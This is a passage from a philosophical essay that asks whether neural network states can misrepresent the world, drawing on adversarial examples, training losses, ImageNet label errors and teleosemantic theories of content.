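| Hexagon, octagon | Hexagon, octagon | Yes | Yes |

"The network misrepresents the hexagon and octagon as the same" is more informative than "the network departs from the simpler model". We learn from it which variable has the unexpected value and that the rest of the network is working as usual, so we can predict all three answers. We can also predict that switching the first pair's state to "different" would correct the first two answers. But we could convey all of this by saying that the hexagon and octagon put the network into the state that identical shapes normally produce. "Misrepresents" adds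 to this neutral description the claim that the state is wrong.

Geiger and colleagues point out that a slightly more complicated model would match the network exactly. Its first variable has one value when the two shapes are identical or are a hexagon and an octagon, and another value for all other pairs. Under this model, the network's internal processing contains no error. To say that the network misrepresents the shapes, we need a reason to prefer the simpler model even though it fits less well.

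They suggest that simpler models may generally predict better, which is a good reason to begin with the simpler model when we don't yet know the exceptions. Once we know about the hexagon and octagon, however, the more complicated model predicts everything the simpler one does and gets these shapes right as well. Something can also depart from a simple model without being mistaken, as a real pendulum does when it slows down, unlike one in a model without friction.

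Their other suggestion is that a larger system containing the network might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. The simpler model would then describe what the network is being pulled towards. This is a better reason, and it resembles Adams and Maher's requirement that a system be able to respond to its own errors. But a network whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't tend to correct its errors unless something around it makes it do so.

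We could also appeal to the task, since the network is supposed to compare shapes. By that standard, the first two answers in the table are wrong, and the third is right because the two inner mistakes cancel out. To say that the inner states are wrong in the third case too, we also have to assume that each state has the job of indicating whether its own two shapes are the same.

The simpler model assigns them this job, but only because Geiger and colleagues start by assuming that the inputs already represent shapes and the output already represents yes or no. They explicitly set aside how these states get their content. Given that assumption, causal abstraction can show what the states in between represent, but it can't show that a network has states that are accurate or inaccurate unless we already assume that some are.

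### Adversarial examples

Facchin thinks that explanations of one sort of mistake, the misclassification of adversarial examples, do need content about the world. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it with high confidence, although it looks unchanged to people. Sometimes changing a single pixel is enough. Networks often misclassify the same altered image in the same way, even if they have different designs.

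He argues against Egan's view that content about the world is only a gloss on the mathematics. He claims that mathematical content can explain a pattern of errors only if it varies with the errors. For example, when someone reaches too far for a cup, the motor system may have computed too long a vector, and a longer vector produces a greater overshoot. But networks with different weights make the same mistake about an adversarial image, so their mathematical contents don't vary with their mistakes. He adds that researchers already knew what function these networks compute, because they had built them to compute it, but adversarial examples still surprised them.

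One can reply that a description of the function and the input is sufficient. For example, a simple network might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and add up the results. It classifies a picture as a cat if the total is positive and as a dog if it is negative. Suppose a picture of a cat has a total of 5, and we darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but it lowers the total by 0.001 per pixel, or 10 altogether. The new total is −5, so the network classifies the picture as a dog. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows how mathematics alone could explain why a tiny change in the input makes a large difference to the output.

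The example also shows how two networks with different weights can make the same error, provided that their functions are similar in the relevant respect. Suppose that a second network's weights have the same signs but vary in size between 0.05 and 0.15, with an average of 0.1. The same alteration also lowers this network's total by 10. Facchin counts the weights themselves among the mathematical contents, but Egan can explain the shared error by what the two functions have in common.

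The surprise at adversarial examples doesn't help Facchin much either. Researchers already knew that a classifier turns an image into probabilities for various labels, but that description is very general. Even someone with a list of all the weights may not have worked out what follows from them.

Facchin also points to explanations that researchers have proposed. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), for example, suggest that networks rely on features that help to classify ordinary pictures but stop helping after a small, deliberate alteration. Although they define these features mathematically, Facchin replies that the definition is meant to capture properties of things in the world, and that people's sense of which pictures are alike determines what counts as a small alteration. However, a feature can help to classify pictures by correlating with the right labels, and Egan's theory allows correlations.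 People's sense of similarity explains why the mistake seems strange to us, but we don't need it to explain why the network's output changed.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) are harder to accommodate. They asked people to guess which label a machine would give to adversarial images, and people did much better than chance. They suggest that the networks fail to distinguish looking like a thing from appearing to be that thing. A plush toy may look like a tiger without appearing to be one. This explanation concerns how things look, so it involves content, but much of that content belongs to the people in the experiment. We can say that the network has one label for tigers and gives it to both tigers and toy tigers.

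Facchin's argument is stronger when he quotes Egan's account of failure. In 2017 she explained occasional failures by malfunction, as when a motor system miscalculates a vector. But the network in the cat example computes its function perfectly and still misclassifies a picture of a cat, so comparing the output with the function can't show that the answer is a mistake. Egan can say that the device works normally while the system fails at its task, as she does about a shadow that produces the state for an edge. But then the explanation of the *misclassification* depends on a standard that neither the function nor the input provides.

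This standard applies to the network's output. Facchin's argument doesn't show that any state inside the network is inaccurate, since we can explain how the network produced the wrong label entirely in terms of multiplication and addition.

### Wrong states and misused states

Most of these explanations therefore use the word "representation" without needing any state to be accurate or inaccurate. When researchers say that a layer represents grammatical number because a probe can decode it, they could say instead that the layer carries information about number in an easily usable form. The interventions on Othello-GPT show that the network used information about the board, and we can also describe that result fully without calling any state accurate. Explanations of a network's mistakes do depend on a standard of correctness, because researchers can't explain why an answer was wrong without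 accepting that it was wrong.

Researchers go further when they blame an error on a particular internal state. Baker and colleagues consider a robot hand that grasps at empty space. To explain or fix this, an engineer would look for an internal state that had the same effect it would have had if an object had been within reach. That state may have misrepresented the scene, but Baker and colleagues also describe "misuse", in which a state carries good information and a later stage uses it badly. They think this can happen with prism glasses, when a person reaches to the wrong side of an object even though the information about its location survives.

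To decide between these diagnoses, the engineer needs to know what the state was supposed to indicate. If it was supposed to indicate an object within reach, it was wrong. If it was only supposed to indicate a certain pattern in the camera image, it may have been right, and the mistake came later. Such an explanation does attribute an accuracy condition to a state inside the network. But the engineer could often repair the robot at either stage, and might choose whichever is easier. The accuracy condition would then reflect her convenience, as Egan would expect, unless how the network acquired the state determines what the state is supposed to indicate.

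## Training objectives and labels as standards of correctness

If training determined what each state is supposed to indicate, the engineer repairing the robot hand would not have to decide this by convenience. Training does involve a standard of some sort, since the loss depends on how well each output fits its target. But the training program works only with numbers, and a network that scores well may be right about something other than what its designers had in mind.

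### What two common losses favour

When the output is a quantity, engineers often use the squared error as the loss. Suppose that a network estimates the diameters of discs from photographs, and that an image 5.7 degrees across comes from the 10 cm disc three times out of four and from the 20 cm disc otherwise. If the photographs look the same, the network has to give the same output for all of them. An output of 10 cm has an average squared error of 0.25 × 10² = 25, and an output of 20 cm has one of 0.75 × 10² = 75. The best output is the average diameter, 12.5 cm, with an average squared error of 18.75. In general, if the targets for an input have mean *m* and variance *v*, the average loss for an output *o* is

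*v* + (*o* − *m*)²

which is lowest when *o* equals *m*.

Training therefore favours an answer of 12.5 cm, which is true of neither disc. The same training fits two readings of that answer. A perfectly trained network is wrong every time if its output means that this disc is 12.5 cm across, but right every time if it means that discs which look like this average 12.5 cm.

For classifiers, the usual loss is the logarithmic one, called cross-entropy. If a fraction *f* of the images that look alike have a certain label, and the network gives that label a probability of *q* and everything else to one alternative, the average loss is

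−*f* ln *q* − (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *q* equals *f*. So this loss favours the label frequencies.

If training examples occur as often as a Bayesian model's prior and likelihood imply, the average target for a given input is the model's posterior mean, and the label frequencies for that input are its posterior probabilities. *Uncertainty Prediction Neural Network (UpNet)* (2024) proves that a network trained with squared error approaches the posterior mean, given enough data and the best possible weights. According to *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), cross-entropy training recovers the exact posterior only with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and training that finds the optimum. It also describes a network that was trained only on functions with abrupt steps but makes smooth predictions, as expected if it averages over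 the possible locations of a step.

A network can match a Bayesian estimator in this way without storing a prior separately. In the earlier example where the prior over speeds was as wide as the noise, the network would only have to learn to halve its measurement. *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback* (Orhan and Ma, 2016) reports training small networks on nine tasks from perception research, including the combination of two cues. After each trial the networks received only the right answer, never a probability. They still came close to the Bayesian optimum on all nine tasks.

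In one test, a network learned from just 50 examples in which the two cues were always equally reliable. When the cues then differed in reliability, it still gave them roughly the right weights, and its error was only about 11 percent above the optimum. This resembles Maloney and Mamassian's test of whether an observer can use what it has learned in new combinations. But Orhan and Ma varied only the reliability of the cues, and they attribute the success partly to the best weights staying the same when both cues improve equally. The result doesn't show that the network had a prior that could have been swapped for another.

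### Eighty labels and seventy huskies

The posterior that a network approaches is about whatever supplied its training targets, which may not be what its designers care about. Suppose that a network cannot distinguish 100 of its training images. Eighty are labeled "husky", but 10 of those show wolves. The other 20 are correctly labeled "wolf". The network's probability for "husky" on these images will therefore approach 80%, the share with that label, although only 70% show huskies.

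| Probability the network gives to "husky" | Average loss with the given labels | Average loss with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.639 |
| 0.7 | 0.526 | 0.611 |

Training on these labels moves the network's output away from the true proportion of huskies. We could say that its output of 0.8 is correct, because 80 percent of such images are labelled "husky", or that it is mistaken, because only 70 percent show a husky. The training program supports the first reading, since it compares the output with the label and has no access to the animal. The engineers' behaviour supports the second. If they found out about the ten wolves, they would change the labels and would not say that the network had been right.

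A network can also be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Suppose all 100 images show huskies, but someone mistakenly labelled ten of them "wolf". The best output is then 0.9 for "husky", and a network that has to pick one answer picks "husky" every time. It is right about every animal, although it matches only 90 of the labels.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers checked each one. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. In the ImageNet validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually test networks, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6 percent. Experts then examined a sample that included images the algorithm had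 not flagged, which raised the estimate to nearly 20 percent. In more than half of the problems they found among the unflagged images, two labels were both correct.

For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, the workers agreed on a different label. On these images alone, a large network called NASNet ranked first of 34 by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning systematic errors in the labels. That is plausible, but some reversal was inevitable, because a network that matches a wrong label can't also match the corrected one. The algorithm that proposed the corrected labels also relied on the predictions of ResNet-50, which probably favours networks of the same family, such as ResNet-18. Across the whole corrected test set, the ranking hardly changed.

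*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that networks learn patterns created by the way the labels were collected. ImageNet's makers searched the internet for a category and asked people whether each picture contained it. A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too. If a network chose at random among the correct answers for the pictures labelled "desktop computer", it would match the original label about 30 percent of the time. Two of the best networks matched it 71 percent of the time, so they had learned which of several correct answers was likely to be the label. Presumably, pictures that turn up in a search for desktop computers differ in subtle ways from those that turn up in a search for monitors.

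Beyer and colleagues also collected new labels from human raters. When a recent network's answer differed from the original label and only one of them matched the new labels, it was more often the network's answer. So the networks had also learned to correct some errors of the kind found in their training labels.

The most thorough relabelling so far is Volkov, Kisel and colleagues' *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). Seven trained annotators found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the images needed more than one label, and that 3.8 percent showed nothing from any ImageNet category. Networks trained directly on labelled images gained least from the corrections. The accuracy of the best one rose from 91.33 to 91.38 percent, while that of GPT-5.4, a language model that also handles pictures, rose from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. We would expect this if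 the networks trained directly on labelled images had been marked correct for reproducing errors. However, the annotators could see language models' suggestions while checking their work, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these may have influenced them.

### Four candidate standards

At least four things could determine whether a network's answer is right: the label, the property the labellers meant to mark, the designers' purpose, and how people use the network after training. They give different results in three cases.

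In the first case, a wolf in the training set has the label "husky", and the network answers "husky". In the second, every wolf in the training set stands on snow and no husky does, so the network learns to detect snow, a spurious cue, and answers "wolf" for a new picture of a husky on snow. In the third, a computer fills a network with random weights that happen to be identical to those of a trained classifier.

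| Standard | Mislabelled wolf, answer "husky" | Husky on snow, answer "wolf" | Same weights by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Right | No verdict until someone labels the picture | No standard |
| The property the labellers meant | Wrong | Wrong | No standard |
| The designers' purpose | Wrong, if the purpose is to recognise animals | Wrong, on the same condition | No standard |
| The use after training | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | A standard once someone uses it |

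The label is the only one of the four standards that appears in the loss, but it can't be the whole standard if a network can be wrong about a picture that nobody has labelled. A defender could appeal to the label that somebody *would* attach, but people choose labels by looking at what is in the picture, so this comes close to the second standard. The labels in the snow example also fit "on snow" as well as they fit "wolf", so nothing in the training data shows that the network learned the wrong thing.

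The second standard matches the judgments most people would make, and it can also depend on facts that aren't visible in the picture. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper", but the snake is a sidewinder, a very similar species. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Labellers don't always have a definite property in mind. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their definitions repeatedly, because questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun came up only as they worked. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), the original ImageNet annotators only had to confirm or reject one proposed label. Someone who confirmed "desktop computer" did not mean to deny that there was a monitor. Judged by what the annotator meant, a network that answers "monitor" is right, although it is marked wrong.

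An inaccurate output may serve the designers' purpose better than an accurate one. Suppose the designers want to warn farmers about wolves, so they count the loss three times for every image that shows a wolf. With 70 huskies and 30 wolves, all correctly labelled, the probability for "wolf" that minimizes the weighted loss is 90/(90 + 70), or about 0.56, although only 30 percent of the animals are wolves. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a case like Burge's oversensitive predator detector. The designers' purpose provides a standard of success, as Springle's account of perception does, but a successful output need not be accurate.

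How people use a classifier after training varies even more. Someone might discover that the flawed classifier is good at finding snowy photographs and use it only for that. The answer "wolf" for the husky on snow would then be what this user wanted, but still wrong for the farmer.

However, of the four, only use could give the chance network a standard. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss Donald Davidson's similar example of Swampman, whom lightning accidentally creates in a swamp as a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. If a state's content depends on its history, Swampman's states have no content. They report Nicholas Shea's answer that Swampman would lack settled content at first but could acquire it by interacting with his environment and learning from feedback. The chance network could acquire content in the same way, unless its weights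 never change and nobody reacts to its mistakes.

An ordinary copy of a trained network raises no such problem, because it has its weights as a result of the original's training. The chance network gives the same answers as the trained one, by the same steps, so we don't need the training history to explain how either produces an answer. We need it to explain why the trained network's weights sort dogs from wolves well, whereas the chance network's weights do so by luck. Even this explanation may need only the fact that the labels correlated with the animals. Someone who wants to pass Burge's test of triviality has to show that the explanation also needs the network's answers to be accurate or inaccurate.

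### From the output to the states inside

All four standards apply to the network's output, and the loss compares only that output with a target. A standard of correctness for an inner state therefore has to come from what the state contributes to the output.

Suppose the output is the sum of two inner activations, *a* and *b*, and the target is 10. The loss is zero if *a* is 4 and *b* is 6, and also if *a* is 7 and *b* is 3. If they are 4 and 7, the output is too high by 1, but the loss doesn't determine which activation is wrong. Training would change the weights to lower both, because lowering either reduces the loss.

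Teleosemantic theories, which explain content by function, offer a way to give inner states their own standard of correctness. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, illustrate the idea with a neuron in the frog, which is supposed to indicate flies because doing so helped the frog to feed and evolution selected the neuron for this. Similarly, we could say that an inner state of a network is supposed to indicate whatever made it useful in training. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that it is less clear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but that on some prominent theories learning is enough.

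In the snow example, we still have to decide what made the state useful. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which uses ideas from teleosemantics to explain content in AI systems, reports Jerry Fodor's objection that a state's function can't determine which of two properties it represents if they always occur together, such as being a fly and being a small, dark, flying thing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the view that a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, which might be the training conditions. But the state correlated perfectly with both snow and wolves in training, so its correlations there don't determine which of the two it represents.

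"Snow" seems the better answer, because the state would also respond to snow without a wolf. The state is then accurate for the husky on snow, and the mistake comes later, when the network goes from snow to "wolf". If white sand produced the state, we could say that it misrepresents the sand as snow, since snow, not sand, made it useful in training. This is probably the best argument that training gives an inner state an accuracy condition. Yet training required only that a large white area in the image go with the label "wolf". If the state is supposed to indicate a white area, it is accurate for the sand too. The training history includes both the snow and the white areas it caused, so we need some further reason to choose the snow.

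*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can determine what a state represents only if some organised part of the system already uses the state, so selection can't explain how representation first arises. A network with random weights has no such organisation, and its later layers change along with the earlier ones. A defender of the selection account can accept this and claim only that the states have content by the end of training, when later layers do use them in an organised way. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a state's content depends on inputs, outputs, training examples or other states.

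### Training without labels

Many networks learn from unlabelled data. In self-supervised training, the target is part of the data, such as the next word of a text or a hidden patch of a picture, and the same losses apply. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training texts, followed by "Canberra" 60 times and "Sydney" 40 times. If the rest of the context doesn't help, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4. If all the writers had put "Sydney", it would be lowest when the network gave "Sydney" a probability of 1.

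A network that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4 is therefore right about how the texts continue. We need another standard to call it wrong about Australia's capital. The people who wrote the texts are the closest thing to labellers here, and many of them meant to name the capital. But others were telling jokes or inventing characters who get it wrong, so the writers did not all mean to mark the same property.

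*The Vector Grounding Problem* suggests that a function such as predicting the next word isn't enough to set a standard that involves the world. It appeals instead to "ultimate functions", the broader goals that a network achieves by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately. Engineers might, for example, continue training the network with people's ratings of whether its answers are true. A false answer about Australia would then usually raise the loss. But the program would still have access only to the ratings, so a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital would cause the same problem as the mislabelled wolves.

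Inner states might be wrong about something even if the outputs are only about text. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, probes decoded the board from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, although the network had trained only on lists of moves. If the state for a black square were the one that normally goes with white, the network might predict an illegal move, and we could sensibly trace this to an error about the board. However, the list of moves determines the board, so the state would be wrong about something that follows from the network's input. By contrast, nobody can work out Australia's capital from a text that gets it wrong.

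*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a better test, in which Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the locations of cities from the activations of Llama-2, a language model trained on text. Suppose the model's state for some town indicates a place 200 km away from it because most of the training texts make that mistake. The state would be wrong about the town but well suited to predicting the texts. States of this kind generally correlate with both locations and what people write about locations. If a state represents whatever it correlates with in training, we could say that these states represent locations and that this one misrepresents its town, although it matches what people write more closely. As with the networks that learned to group pictures by gloss without gloss labels, the researchers had to decide which property to look for.

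Huh and colleagues have proposed that large networks develop similar inner states because they all increasingly approximate one underlying reality, which might suggest that reality is the standard of correctness. Landau and Keren reply that the evidence shows only whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar. Two networks could match closely in this way while both misplace a town by 200 km. Gröger and colleagues also found that much of the reported similarity disappears after correcting for network size, though some local similarity remains.

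### Whether the standard belongs only to the users

These difficulties might suggest that the standard belongs only to the people who build and use the network. Suppose a classifier has two output units, and a separate file names the first "husky" and the second "wolf". If somebody swaps the names, the network still does the same calculations, but most of its answers become wrong. The network is subject to a standard that only people apply, like Adams and Maher's window that ought to be shut.

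One reply is that swapping the names in the file doesn't change what the units respond to. Training made the first unit respond to huskies, and it still does. This is true, but it shows only that the correlation between the unit and huskies doesn't depend on the file. Someone who thinks the standard belongs to the users can agree and still ask why responding to a wolf is a *mistake*.

Another reply is that users can be wrong about whether the network is right. In the husky example, nobody might ever notice the ten wolves. So the standard can't be whatever the users believe. But it could still come from what they want, which is to recognise animals, because people can want something without knowing whether they have got it.

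A defender of the network's own standard can also appeal to natural functions. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that for philosophers such as Fred Dretske, the functions that give states their content are part of the natural world and not relative to any person. A heart has the function of pumping blood whether or not anyone knows it. If training gives functions to a network's states, those states would also keep their functions if everyone forgot what the network was for. One objection is that people chose the labels and the loss, whereas nobody chose what evolution would favour.

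That difference may not matter much, since people also chose which sheepdogs to breed, and a sheepdog's eyesight still serves the dog. A more important difference is that the dog, unlike the classifier, has a use for seeing correctly. The classifier doesn't need to avoid wolves, and once its weights are fixed, its mistakes don't affect how it operates afterward.

A robot that keeps learning from its failed grasps is a harder case for the view that only users have standards. Its designers chose the goal, but whether the hand closes on an object doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and the robot changes its behaviour after a failure even with nobody watching. It therefore meets Adams and Maher's condition that a system must be able to respond to its own errors. Burge could still object that the robot's standard is one for grasping, and that we can explain a failed grasp without calling any of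 the robot's states inaccurate.
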